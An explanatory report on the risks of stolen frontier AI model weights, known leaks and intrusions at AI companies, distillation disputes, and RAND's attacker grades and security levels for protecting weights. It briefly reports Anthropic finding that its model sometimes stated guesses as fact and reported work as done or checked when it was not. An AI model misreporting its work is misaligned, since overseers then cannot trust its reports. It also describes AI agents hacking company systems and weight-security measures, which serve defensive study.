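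How much a stolen model would help a thief make weapons depends on the skills and resources the thief already has. Under Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model. In June it judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

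The strongest evidence that a model can sometimes make up for missing expertise came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Only three of the six biologists were experts in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease expert did better than all three pairs with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. With only six pairs, though, chance could explain much of the result.

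In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a biological attack. Experts found critical gaps in every plan. The model's output was often too optimistic and rarely included a truly new approach, and the model sometimes continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic didn't test any of the designs in a laboratory, so it can't be sure that they would have worked. In its September 2026 assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

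These results suggest that a stolen model would help a state weapons programme, with its own scientists and laboratories, more than a gang. Anthropic thinks that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe that such states are currently prioritising this.

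There are signs, though, that states are interested in using AI to develop biological weapons. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, an American policy institute, reviewed Anthropic's September findings on misuse before publication and thought they showed state-sponsored bioweapons developers at work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. These users had access only to older models. Anthropic said its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, WDBO reported.

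A rival AI company, or a state that supports one, might want the model for research. It could use the model to write code and produce training data without paying the developer or facing a limit on the number of questions. It could also study the model's internals to look for ways to trick the version the developer still sells, though the developer's outer filters would remain in the way. Anthropic gave Fable 5 filters against work on competing frontier models because it fears speeding up developers whose own safeguards are weaker. A thief could leave out those filters along with the others.

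In the June assessment, Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI, and its staff did not think Mythos 5 was close to replacing experienced researchers. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, the company found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. But *AI #193*, a November 2026 newsletter by thezvi, reports that Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. If that happens, a stolen model could be worth more to a rival than the cost of training it, because it would also help to build the next one.

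### How long the advantage lasts

A thief gains little from a model that is no better than one anyone can download. The usual measure is marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. For a stolen model, the main comparison is with open-weight models, because they too can be used without monitoring or account bans, and they are improving quickly.

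The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. It relied on an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which combines 39 tests into one score. In May 2026 Epoch put the lag at about four months. By that measure, if a thief had stolen the best model on sale in January, anyone could have downloaded a roughly equal one by May. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent open-weight model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot admits it trails the top American models overall but claims it beats Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

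This is a good argument against treating every theft as a permanent shift in power. It applies less well to unreleased models, because the public lag counts only from models that outsiders have been able to test. A rough estimate of the thief's advantage is

months of advantage = lag of open models behind released models + lead of the stolen model over released models − months the thief needs to get it working.

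If the lag is four months, the stolen model is three months ahead of anything on sale, and preparation takes one month, the thief's advantage lasts six months. How far an unreleased model is ahead is normally secret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported on a model that Anthropic used heavily inside the company and had no plans to release. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, although the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Someone who stole Model 2 would have started ahead of everyone who could only buy or download a model.

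The lag may also be longer for the ability the thief wants than the four-month average over 39 tests. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and held it back because of its hacking skills. Seven months later, in November, thezvi reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had compromised Firefox. The comparison is loose, since a single success doesn't show how often GLM 5.3 would succeed, and a different open model might have done it earlier.

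The harm a thief could do also depends on whether defenders have a comparable model. After an open-weight release, defenders can download the model on the same day as attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the filters on leading closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. If a thief took a withheld model, only the developer and its few partners would have a comparable one until others caught up.

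The stolen model can do as much harm in the sixth month as in the first. Its marginal risk falls only because more people have a similar model by then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in total risk.

The harm also continues after free models catch up with the stolen one. The Russian group in Anthropic's report took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. If a thief did the same with a stolen model, the release of an equally good free model four months later would not get the records back. A rival that had used the stolen model to train its own successor would also still have that successor.

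## Has an unreleased model ever been stolen?

No theft of an unreleased frontier model is publicly known. Bengio and colleagues found "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025, and none seems to have emerged by December 2026. That finding covers only publicly confirmed cases and excludes leaks of weights by people with legitimate access, of which there have been several. Outsiders have also stolen technical documents from AI companies, read their internal messages and used a withheld model without permission.

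### Leaked weights

The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The largest model had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, that is 130 GB, which takes about three hours to download on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. Within days, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta asked websites to take down copies, and two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking how the leak had happened, but the files kept circulating. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

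In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a commercial model from Mistral, a French developer. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had watermarked. Mensch suggested, half joking, that the uploader might credit Mistral, but didn't demand the model's removal.

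Miqu was closer to an unreleased model than LLaMA was, since Mistral had shared its weights with only a few customers. Neither leak involved a break-in. These are probably the leaks that RAND counted.

An earlier incident looks more like theft. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small company that sold an image generator, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its code repositories. The company said software and source code had been stolen, but the files that then circulated online also contained working model weights, which hobbyists used to build other image generators. Bengio and colleagues don't count this incident, perhaps because they write about general-purpose AI. NovelAI was already selling the model, and it was far less capable than the models developers withhold today.

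The public learned of all three cases because someone put the files online. A thief who kept the weights private would leave no such evidence.

### Break-ins and spying

The other incidents at AI companies did not involve weights, as far as anyone has said, but they show how long an intrusion can last and how companies find out about it.

In early 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about GPT-4, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026. OpenAI says the intruder reached only channels open to the whole company. Executives told employees that April, but not the public or the FBI, because the intruder had taken no customer data and they believed he had no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher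 at the company, shared a memo he had written, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", with some board members after the break-in.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. According to US prosecutors, he copied the text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. During that time he was working with one Chinese start-up and founding another. Google became suspicious in December 2023, after he uploaded more files while in China. After learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive, it checked his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. Federal agents arrested him in March 2024, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. He copied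 files for a year without Google noticing, although a terabyte of model weights would be much harder to overlook than a thousand documents.

Bengio and colleagues cite an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems as an example of other breaches at leading AI companies. Hackers infiltrated those systems twice in 2023. The first time, hackers linked to China used a stolen signing key, a secret file that let them forge logins, to read the email of senior US officials. The State Department noticed the intrusion in its own logs and alerted Microsoft. In the spring of 2024, a US government review board reported that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

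In the second incident, a group that the US government links to Russian intelligence guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account and then read executives' email. Microsoft detected the breach after about seven weeks and announced it a week later. In March 2024, the company said the hackers had used what they found to access some of its source code.

The signing key is a useful comparison for model weights. Someone copied a valuable file and used it, and one of the largest technology companies in the world could not work out how it was stolen. However, a key is only a few kilobytes, far smaller than a model's weights.

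Three more incidents came to light in 2026. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), a partly opinionated article from an Argentine news site, treats them together:

- In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI in less than 72 hours, starting with a booby-trapped image on its public developer forum. They spent under $3,000 on AI, took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the repository that holds most of the company's code. OpenAI paid them a reward of $6,500.
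- In October, US agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say he had more than 160 hours of recordings, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. OpenAI found the device during a routine check in September. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.
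- Later that month, the start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours through flaws in outside vendors' business software. Its human researchers had tried for a few days and failed, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached salary data, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models.

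Both companies say their weights were safe. OpenAI told Reuters that the repository contains neither weights nor critical details of its models, and Anthropic said Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, so it profits from an alarming story, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had reason to play the findings down. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for The Washington Post, thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

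The three incidents are good evidence that AI companies' office security is weak, but they provide little evidence about how well the weights are protected. Infobae concludes that the companies guard their models closely while running the rest of the business on ordinary office software, and that the models' defenses stopped all three incidents. But there is no sign that any of the people involved tried to get past those defenses. Hacktron reported its findings to OpenAI, Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and the charges against Alfozan concern meetings and documents.

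Ordinary criminals have also attacked AI companies. In October 2026 they broke into Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, and later that month they reached its development machines through a cloud provider. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they obtained invoices, datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase could include model files, but there are no reports that any were stolen.

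The same article describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's paid access to a language model and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. No gang is known to have stolen a frontier model, perhaps partly because a hijacked account gives criminals a capable model straight away, at someone else's expense and without any hardware of their own.

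### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

The April 2026 incident involving Mythos Preview is the closest known case to outsiders misusing a withheld model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relays Bloomberg's account in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. A handful of people in a private Discord group got access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's online address from what they knew of Anthropic's habits, partly thanks to data that other hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company.

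The group gathers information about unreleased models and had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks. Its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic at first confirmed only that it was investigating. It later described an unauthorised way into its models in a risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access path that stayed open for several weeks, included Mythos Preview for about two of them, and lacked the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and it says that nobody took weights or customer data. This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported, since Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, about two weeks after the model's launch.

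If so, outsiders used a withheld model for two weeks before its developer noticed. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That is a guess, and it is reasonable if it means only that China could use the model. To steal the weights, a state would have had to break into different systems.

### Distillation disputes between American and Chinese developers

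American officials use the word "stealing" most often for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and involves no break-in. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones on several tests. OpenAI soon said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

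The dispute reached the US cabinet in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios both called distillation "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Their complaint was mainly economic, that an American company spends heavily to develop an ability and a rival then gets part of it by paying only for the model's answers.

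In September the NSA, CISA and FBI formally made this accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and claimed that the Chinese government probably knew. According to the agencies, the companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide customers' locations, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. They collected billions of tokens, including the models' written-out reasoning, which is especially useful for training.

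The Chinese companies received answers, mostly ones that somebody had paid for, but not the weights. The American companies still have good reason to feel robbed, because they were deceived. The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique in general and describe the violation as a breach of the American companies' terms of use. Breaking those terms is normally a matter for a contract lawsuit, though using false identities might break other laws.

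It is very uncertain how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, writes that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper that it had not trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI, although the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-written text.

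The volume of data doesn't settle the question. Suppose the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each:

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens.

DeepSeek says it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. But a model can learn a lot from a small amount of well-chosen data late in training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1, to make much smaller open-weight models reason far better.

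Some of the agencies' details are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so DeepSeek could not have used either to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later updates.

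For Moonshot, they list gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone may reuse. They also say Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and was unavailable from 12 June until about 1 July, and people in Washington were already arguing about Kimi K3 later in July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but it had little time to build the whole model on them. This doesn't disprove the campaigns, which American companies had reported independently, but the word "core" looks stronger than the published evidence supports.

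### What the lack of known thefts shows

No theft of frontier model weights has been confirmed. Either nobody has succeeded, somebody has succeeded without the developer noticing, or a developer noticed and did not disclose it.

How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let p be the chance, before looking at the record, that a theft has happened, and q the chance that such a theft would be public by now. If the record shows nothing, the chance that a theft has happened becomes

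p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q).

Suppose p is 20%. If nine in ten thefts become public, the lack of any public report lowers the chance of a theft to about 2%. If one in ten does, the chance falls only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but the first case roughly describes theft by criminals and the second theft by spies. A gang that wanted money would have to offer the model to buyers or threaten to publish it, and somebody who wanted attention would post it, as happened with LLaMA. An intelligence service would tell nobody. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that no gang has stolen a frontier model, but weak evidence that no state has.

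The six accused Chinese companies probably did not have the weights of the American models they were distilling. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six and a half months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A company with a leading American model's weights could have closed most of that gap at once, and would have had little reason to buy millions of the model's answers through resellers. A government could still have the weights and be keeping them from its own companies for fear of revealing the theft.

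The second explanation, an undetected theft, is hard to dismiss, because Ding copied files for a year without being caught and Microsoft did not notice the theft of its signing key. But a theft should be easier for a frontier developer to detect, since it has far fewer places to watch than Microsoft has email accounts.

The third explanation also has a precedent, since OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public. A theft of weights would be harder to keep quiet because more people would have to respond to it, some governments now require reports of serious incidents, and investors would want to know. In its October 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic warned that states might break in, that people might take jobs under false identities, and that outsiders might pressure employees for secrets, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But companies include such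 warnings whether or not an incident has occurred.

Several observations would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Outside investigators check a developer's access logs and outgoing traffic and can account for every copy of the weights | No theft, if the logs are complete and an intruder could not have altered them |
| Hired attackers copy a dummy weight file, and the defenders miss it | Earlier thefts may have gone undetected |
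| A model turns up elsewhere with a withheld model's watermark or the same peculiar mistakes, and the developer's records show no alarm | An undetected theft or leak |
| A former employee, a court case or a confidential report to a government reveals a theft that the developer knew about | An undisclosed theft |
| A rival suddenly matches a withheld model without enough chips to have trained its own | Possibly a theft, though distillation or a better training method could also explain it |

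The exercise with a dummy file would be especially useful because it would show roughly how often defenders notice a theft. A developer whose staff caught 19 of 20 attempts could trust logs that show no theft much more than one that had never run the exercise. But that detection rate would apply only to attackers about as skilled as those it hired, and a foreign intelligence service may be more skilled.

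## How are model weights protected, and against whom?

How much security a developer needs depends on which attackers it wants to stop. Keeping a student away from a weight file is easy, but perhaps no company today can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five grades and lists the minimum defences that would probably stop each one. Later researchers have largely used the same scale.

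### Five grades of attacker

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts for the report. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest included government security specialists, security professionals from other industries and two experts on insider threats. They also searched public records for real break-ins. The report lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. It includes a method if the researchers found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for secret cases.

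RAND grades attackers by "operational capacity", or OC. An OC1 attacker is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks, up to $10,000 and some hacking tools of their own. OC3 is a team of ten experienced professionals, such as a well-known criminal group, with several months and up to $1 million. OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal group but starts with access to the company's systems. Stopping either takes a similar investment.

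The top two grades mainly describe operations by states. An OC4 operation has 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications. The most capable states can run more than 100 operations of this size every year. An OC5 operation has 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. Even the most capable states run only a handful of these.

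The experts then estimated how likely a single attacker of each grade was to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. This table shows the score for the most feasible method in each category:

| Category of attack | OC1: amateur | OC2: lone professional | OC3: criminal group or insider | OC4: state, standard operation | OC5: state, top priority |
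|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Misusing existing logins | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Breaking the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Going round the main defences, for example through a forgotten copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking AI software or the model itself | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping or reaching isolated networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
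| Physical access | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Attacking through a supplier | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing, threatening or planting people | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

These are not the chances of stealing the weights. The experts had to imagine an average technology company with only basic protection, and an attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker a step closer to the weights. A frontier developer should be harder to attack than that, and most thefts would take several steps. But each score also covers only one operation. If a method has a 30% chance of success and five groups try it independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

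1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Amateurs rely mostly on tricking employees, finding exposed passwords and attacking software that nobody has updated. Criminals and insiders (OC3) can do much more, and the score for bribery rises from 1 to 4 at this level. Nine methods score 1 for everyone below OC4, although RAND's text counts eight. These include armed break-ins, planting a spy among job applicants and picking up signals that a computer leaks while running. A company that has worried only about criminals may have no defence against any of them.

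The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about suppliers, spies and physical break-ins. Most agreed that the methods aimed at AI systems were hard to judge. RAND warns that the scores may be too low, partly because many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

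### Five security levels

RAND matches each grade of attacker with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A defence against an attack method generally first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that method. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Access controls on the weights, a log of who opened them, two-step login |
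| SL2 | Lone professionals and low-effort attacks by skilled groups (OC2) | Weights on servers only, physical security keys for staff, a test by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | A few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations (OC4) | Confidential computing, upload limits built into hardware, dedicated hardware for every outside connection |
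| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few permitted suppliers |

The definitions are more cautious at the highest level. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks of its grade, while an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. A score of 1 still means an attack has some chance of success, so a company that has done everything on the SL3 list may have no defence against an attack that a criminal group could carry out one time in ten. RAND describes the lists as estimated minimum requirements, not a complete standard.

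The higher levels also require independent layers of security, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces another. SL3 requires two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If each layer stopped nine attackers in ten, two layers would let through one in 100 and four layers one in 10,000. This calculation holds only if the layers really are independent. If a stolen administrator's login opens three of the four layers, only one layer still protects the company.

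The experts nearly agreed on SL1 and SL2. On stopping the most capable attackers, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 is enough against everyone to the view that no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 attacker. SL5 is therefore better understood as a target for engineers than as a level of protection known to work.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Most other protections depend on knowing where the weights are. At SL2, employees may still copy them between servers, so the security team has to block copies that break the rules or keep searching the network for them. At SL3 there are only a few central stores, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers, and a researcher can't simply create another. RAND estimates that state attackers have a better than 80% chance of exploiting a less secure copy at the average company.

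Each store then needs a short list of people who may use it. At SL2, only employees whose work requires it have access, and they confirm their identity with a physical security key. They must confirm it again before any sensitive action if more than a short time has passed, for example 60 seconds. The system records every sensitive action in a log that accepts new entries but no changes, so an intruder can't delete the evidence.

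RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

SL3 adds approval by more than one person for sensitive actions. For example, an engineer who wants to move a copy of the weights must send a request, which a colleague confirms with their own key before the system acts. A thief who has stolen one login or bribed one employee then needs a second login or employee. This protection depends on the colleague reading each request, and someone who approves 40 a day may stop doing so.

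Most people who use the weights don't need to read them, so they can work through a hardened interface, a small program between the staff and the file. The program might accept a question and return the model's answer, or accept some examples and start a fine-tuning run, but it has no command for handing over the weights. RAND recommends that it offer only simple forms of access and contain as little outside code as possible, because every extra feature could contain a flaw. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd on persistent attackers: "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." With a good interface, several hundred researchers could work with a model while only a few engineers could copy it.

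### Encryption at rest and in use

Encryption makes the weight file unusable without the key. At SL2, the company encrypts the stored weights with 256-bit keys and keeps those keys in a separate management system, so someone who steals a disk from the data centre cannot read the weights on it.

The server still has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because computing directly on encrypted data is far too slow for a large model. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are decrypted. Before the server receives the key, its chips prove cryptographically that they are running the approved software. While the model runs, the hardware prevents other programs, including the data centre operator's, from reading its memory.

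Confidential computing uses hardware to protect model weights while the model is running. In 2024, RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, although it wasn't yet ready for everyday use with large models. Its use has spread since then. *CloakLM* reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 can protect a whole rack of accelerators together, but not the connections between racks. It also reports that the protection adds roughly 10–20% to delay, which is one reason most models still run without it. The accelerators' own memory remains unencrypted. The hardware controls which programs may read that memory, but someone who could attach a probe to the chips might get past those controls.

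*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important tasks in AI security. This suggests that the companies have not finished installing it.

### Upload limits

An upload limit takes advantage of the size of the weights. The time a thief needs to send a file out is

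time = file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second.

A file of 2 TB contains 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, it takes

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

A thief with a fast connection could copy a 2-terabyte file of model weights overnight. If transfers are limited to 10 megabits per second, copying the same file takes about 18.5 days.

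The model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so 10 megabits per second is enough for roughly 300,000 tokens a second, or about 6,000 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. A popular product would need many times that, especially if the model also produced images or video. A withheld model used only by employees and a few partners could operate under a much lower limit on outgoing data than one sold to the public.

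The delay helps only if somebody notices the transfer in time. Microsoft took about seven weeks to detect the Russian group that was reading its executives' email. A limit of just under 4 megabits per second would make a 2 TB file take that long to steal. A developer with faster monitoring can set a higher limit, so the two need to be planned together. An intruder who controls a server can switch off a limit enforced only by its software, so RAND requires hardware enforcement at SL4.

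Upload limits divided the experts more sharply than most other measures. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard that would hardly affect normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. For text, the arithmetic supports the first group's view that the limits would hardly affect normal work.

### Staff, buildings and outside attackers

At SL2, the security team trains all employees and sends them fake phishing emails to find out who clicks. At SL3, the company must run an insider-threat programme to identify employees who might steal the weights or be pressured into stealing them. At SL4, the company occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets investors and others who could influence it. These programmes are meant to catch people like Linwei Ding, who uploaded Google's documents for a year.

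Government methods for vetting staff may not suit AI companies. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argues that American security clearances take too long and that companies depend on many engineers who aren't US citizens. She also thinks that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would slow research too much. Someone would have to devise a faster system that still caught spies.

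Physical protection starts with the guards and locked doors of an ordinary cloud data centre. SL3 requires two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public area to the machines, and regular searches for hidden devices. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. SL4 bans personal devices near the weights and adds protection against the simplest ways of reading signals that leak from the machines.

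At SL5, the weights are on a network with no connection to the outside world, and even people allowed inside can't take out large amounts of data. A model on such a network can't answer customers' questions over the internet, so RAND makes an exception for models in commercial use and calls for new hardware to protect them. A developer loses little by isolating an unreleased model that only a small research team needs, but it loses more once the company's programmers want the model for their daily work or outside partners get accounts.

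A company can test these protections by paying people to attack them. At SL2, an accredited outside firm tests the system. At SL3, an elite team gets ample funding, the designs and the source code, and also plays the part of a dishonest employee. SL4 adds repeated attempts to extract the weights, by hand and with automated tools, by people who know from experience how intelligence agencies work. These attacks can show the company what to fix, but their failure does not prove that nobody can extract the weights.

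### Where developers stand

No public audit is known to have graded a frontier developer on RAND's scale, so the available figures are estimates. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She also mentioned that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops. A company that allowed this would not meet SL2, so her estimate may have been too high for some developers.

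More recent evidence is limited. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion study RAND published in July 2026, covers how to protect the research ideas behind AI models. These are harder to secure than weights because they are also in documents, chat messages and people's heads. The study says that the measures at its lower levels match good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". This is a supposition, as the study did not involve inspecting any developers.

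The Hacktron break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 cost under $3,000, well within an OC2 attacker's budget. OpenAI says the weights were safe, so the incident doesn't show that the protection of the weights was below SL2. But SL2 also covers staff accounts and the rest of the company network, where OpenAI apparently fell short. With AI to help, someone with $3,000 can probably do more damage now than RAND assumed when it set the grades in 2024.

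Without an audit, outsiders can't easily check a company's claim to be at SL3. Public audits would be better than guesses, but the methods for them still need work. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and, as the paper discloses, could profit from this recommendation. That conflict of interest doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

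### Working towards SL5

In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5. It expected that the strongest measures might take about five years to develop and install, probably with help from national security agencies. Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force with Phil Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). In May 2025 the group had about 40 members from across the industry. It wanted to give American AI companies the option of adopting SL5 by about the spring of 2028.

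Thiergart's main idea is to make the systems around the weights radically simpler, because every extra component gives an attacker another way in. She doesn't think there is time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so other safeguards would have to make up for foreign parts. It was still unclear whether a company could let anyone use a model at all under SL5 protection. She estimated that the work had started about three years late.

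A secure weight module might protect a model's weights while the model is in use. RAND proposed this sealed device, which would hold the weights, accept questions and let only answers out. Banks and other companies already keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules, which use a key on request but never reveal it. A model is harder to protect this way because of its size. A key takes up a few dozen bytes and needs very little computing power, whereas a frontier model needs terabytes of fast memory and a server full of accelerators, all of which would have to be inside the sealed device. In 2026 the module had yet to be designed or built, and it was eighth on Gekker and colleagues' list of important tasks.

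Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology have built and tested *CloakLM*, a software defence against attackers who copy model weights from accelerators' memory. Standard programs load the weights into that memory in large unbroken blocks, roughly in the order the model uses them, so someone who copies the raw memory can piece the model together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters the 2 MB pages of memory and periodically reshuffles them. It also fills the connection between the processor and the accelerators with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying the memory over that link.

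Researchers tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with it, they could not rebuild 64 MB in the same time. Those 64 MB fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) ways, and the simulated thief had to try the arrangements one by one. The model answered as quickly as before, and each reshuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds.

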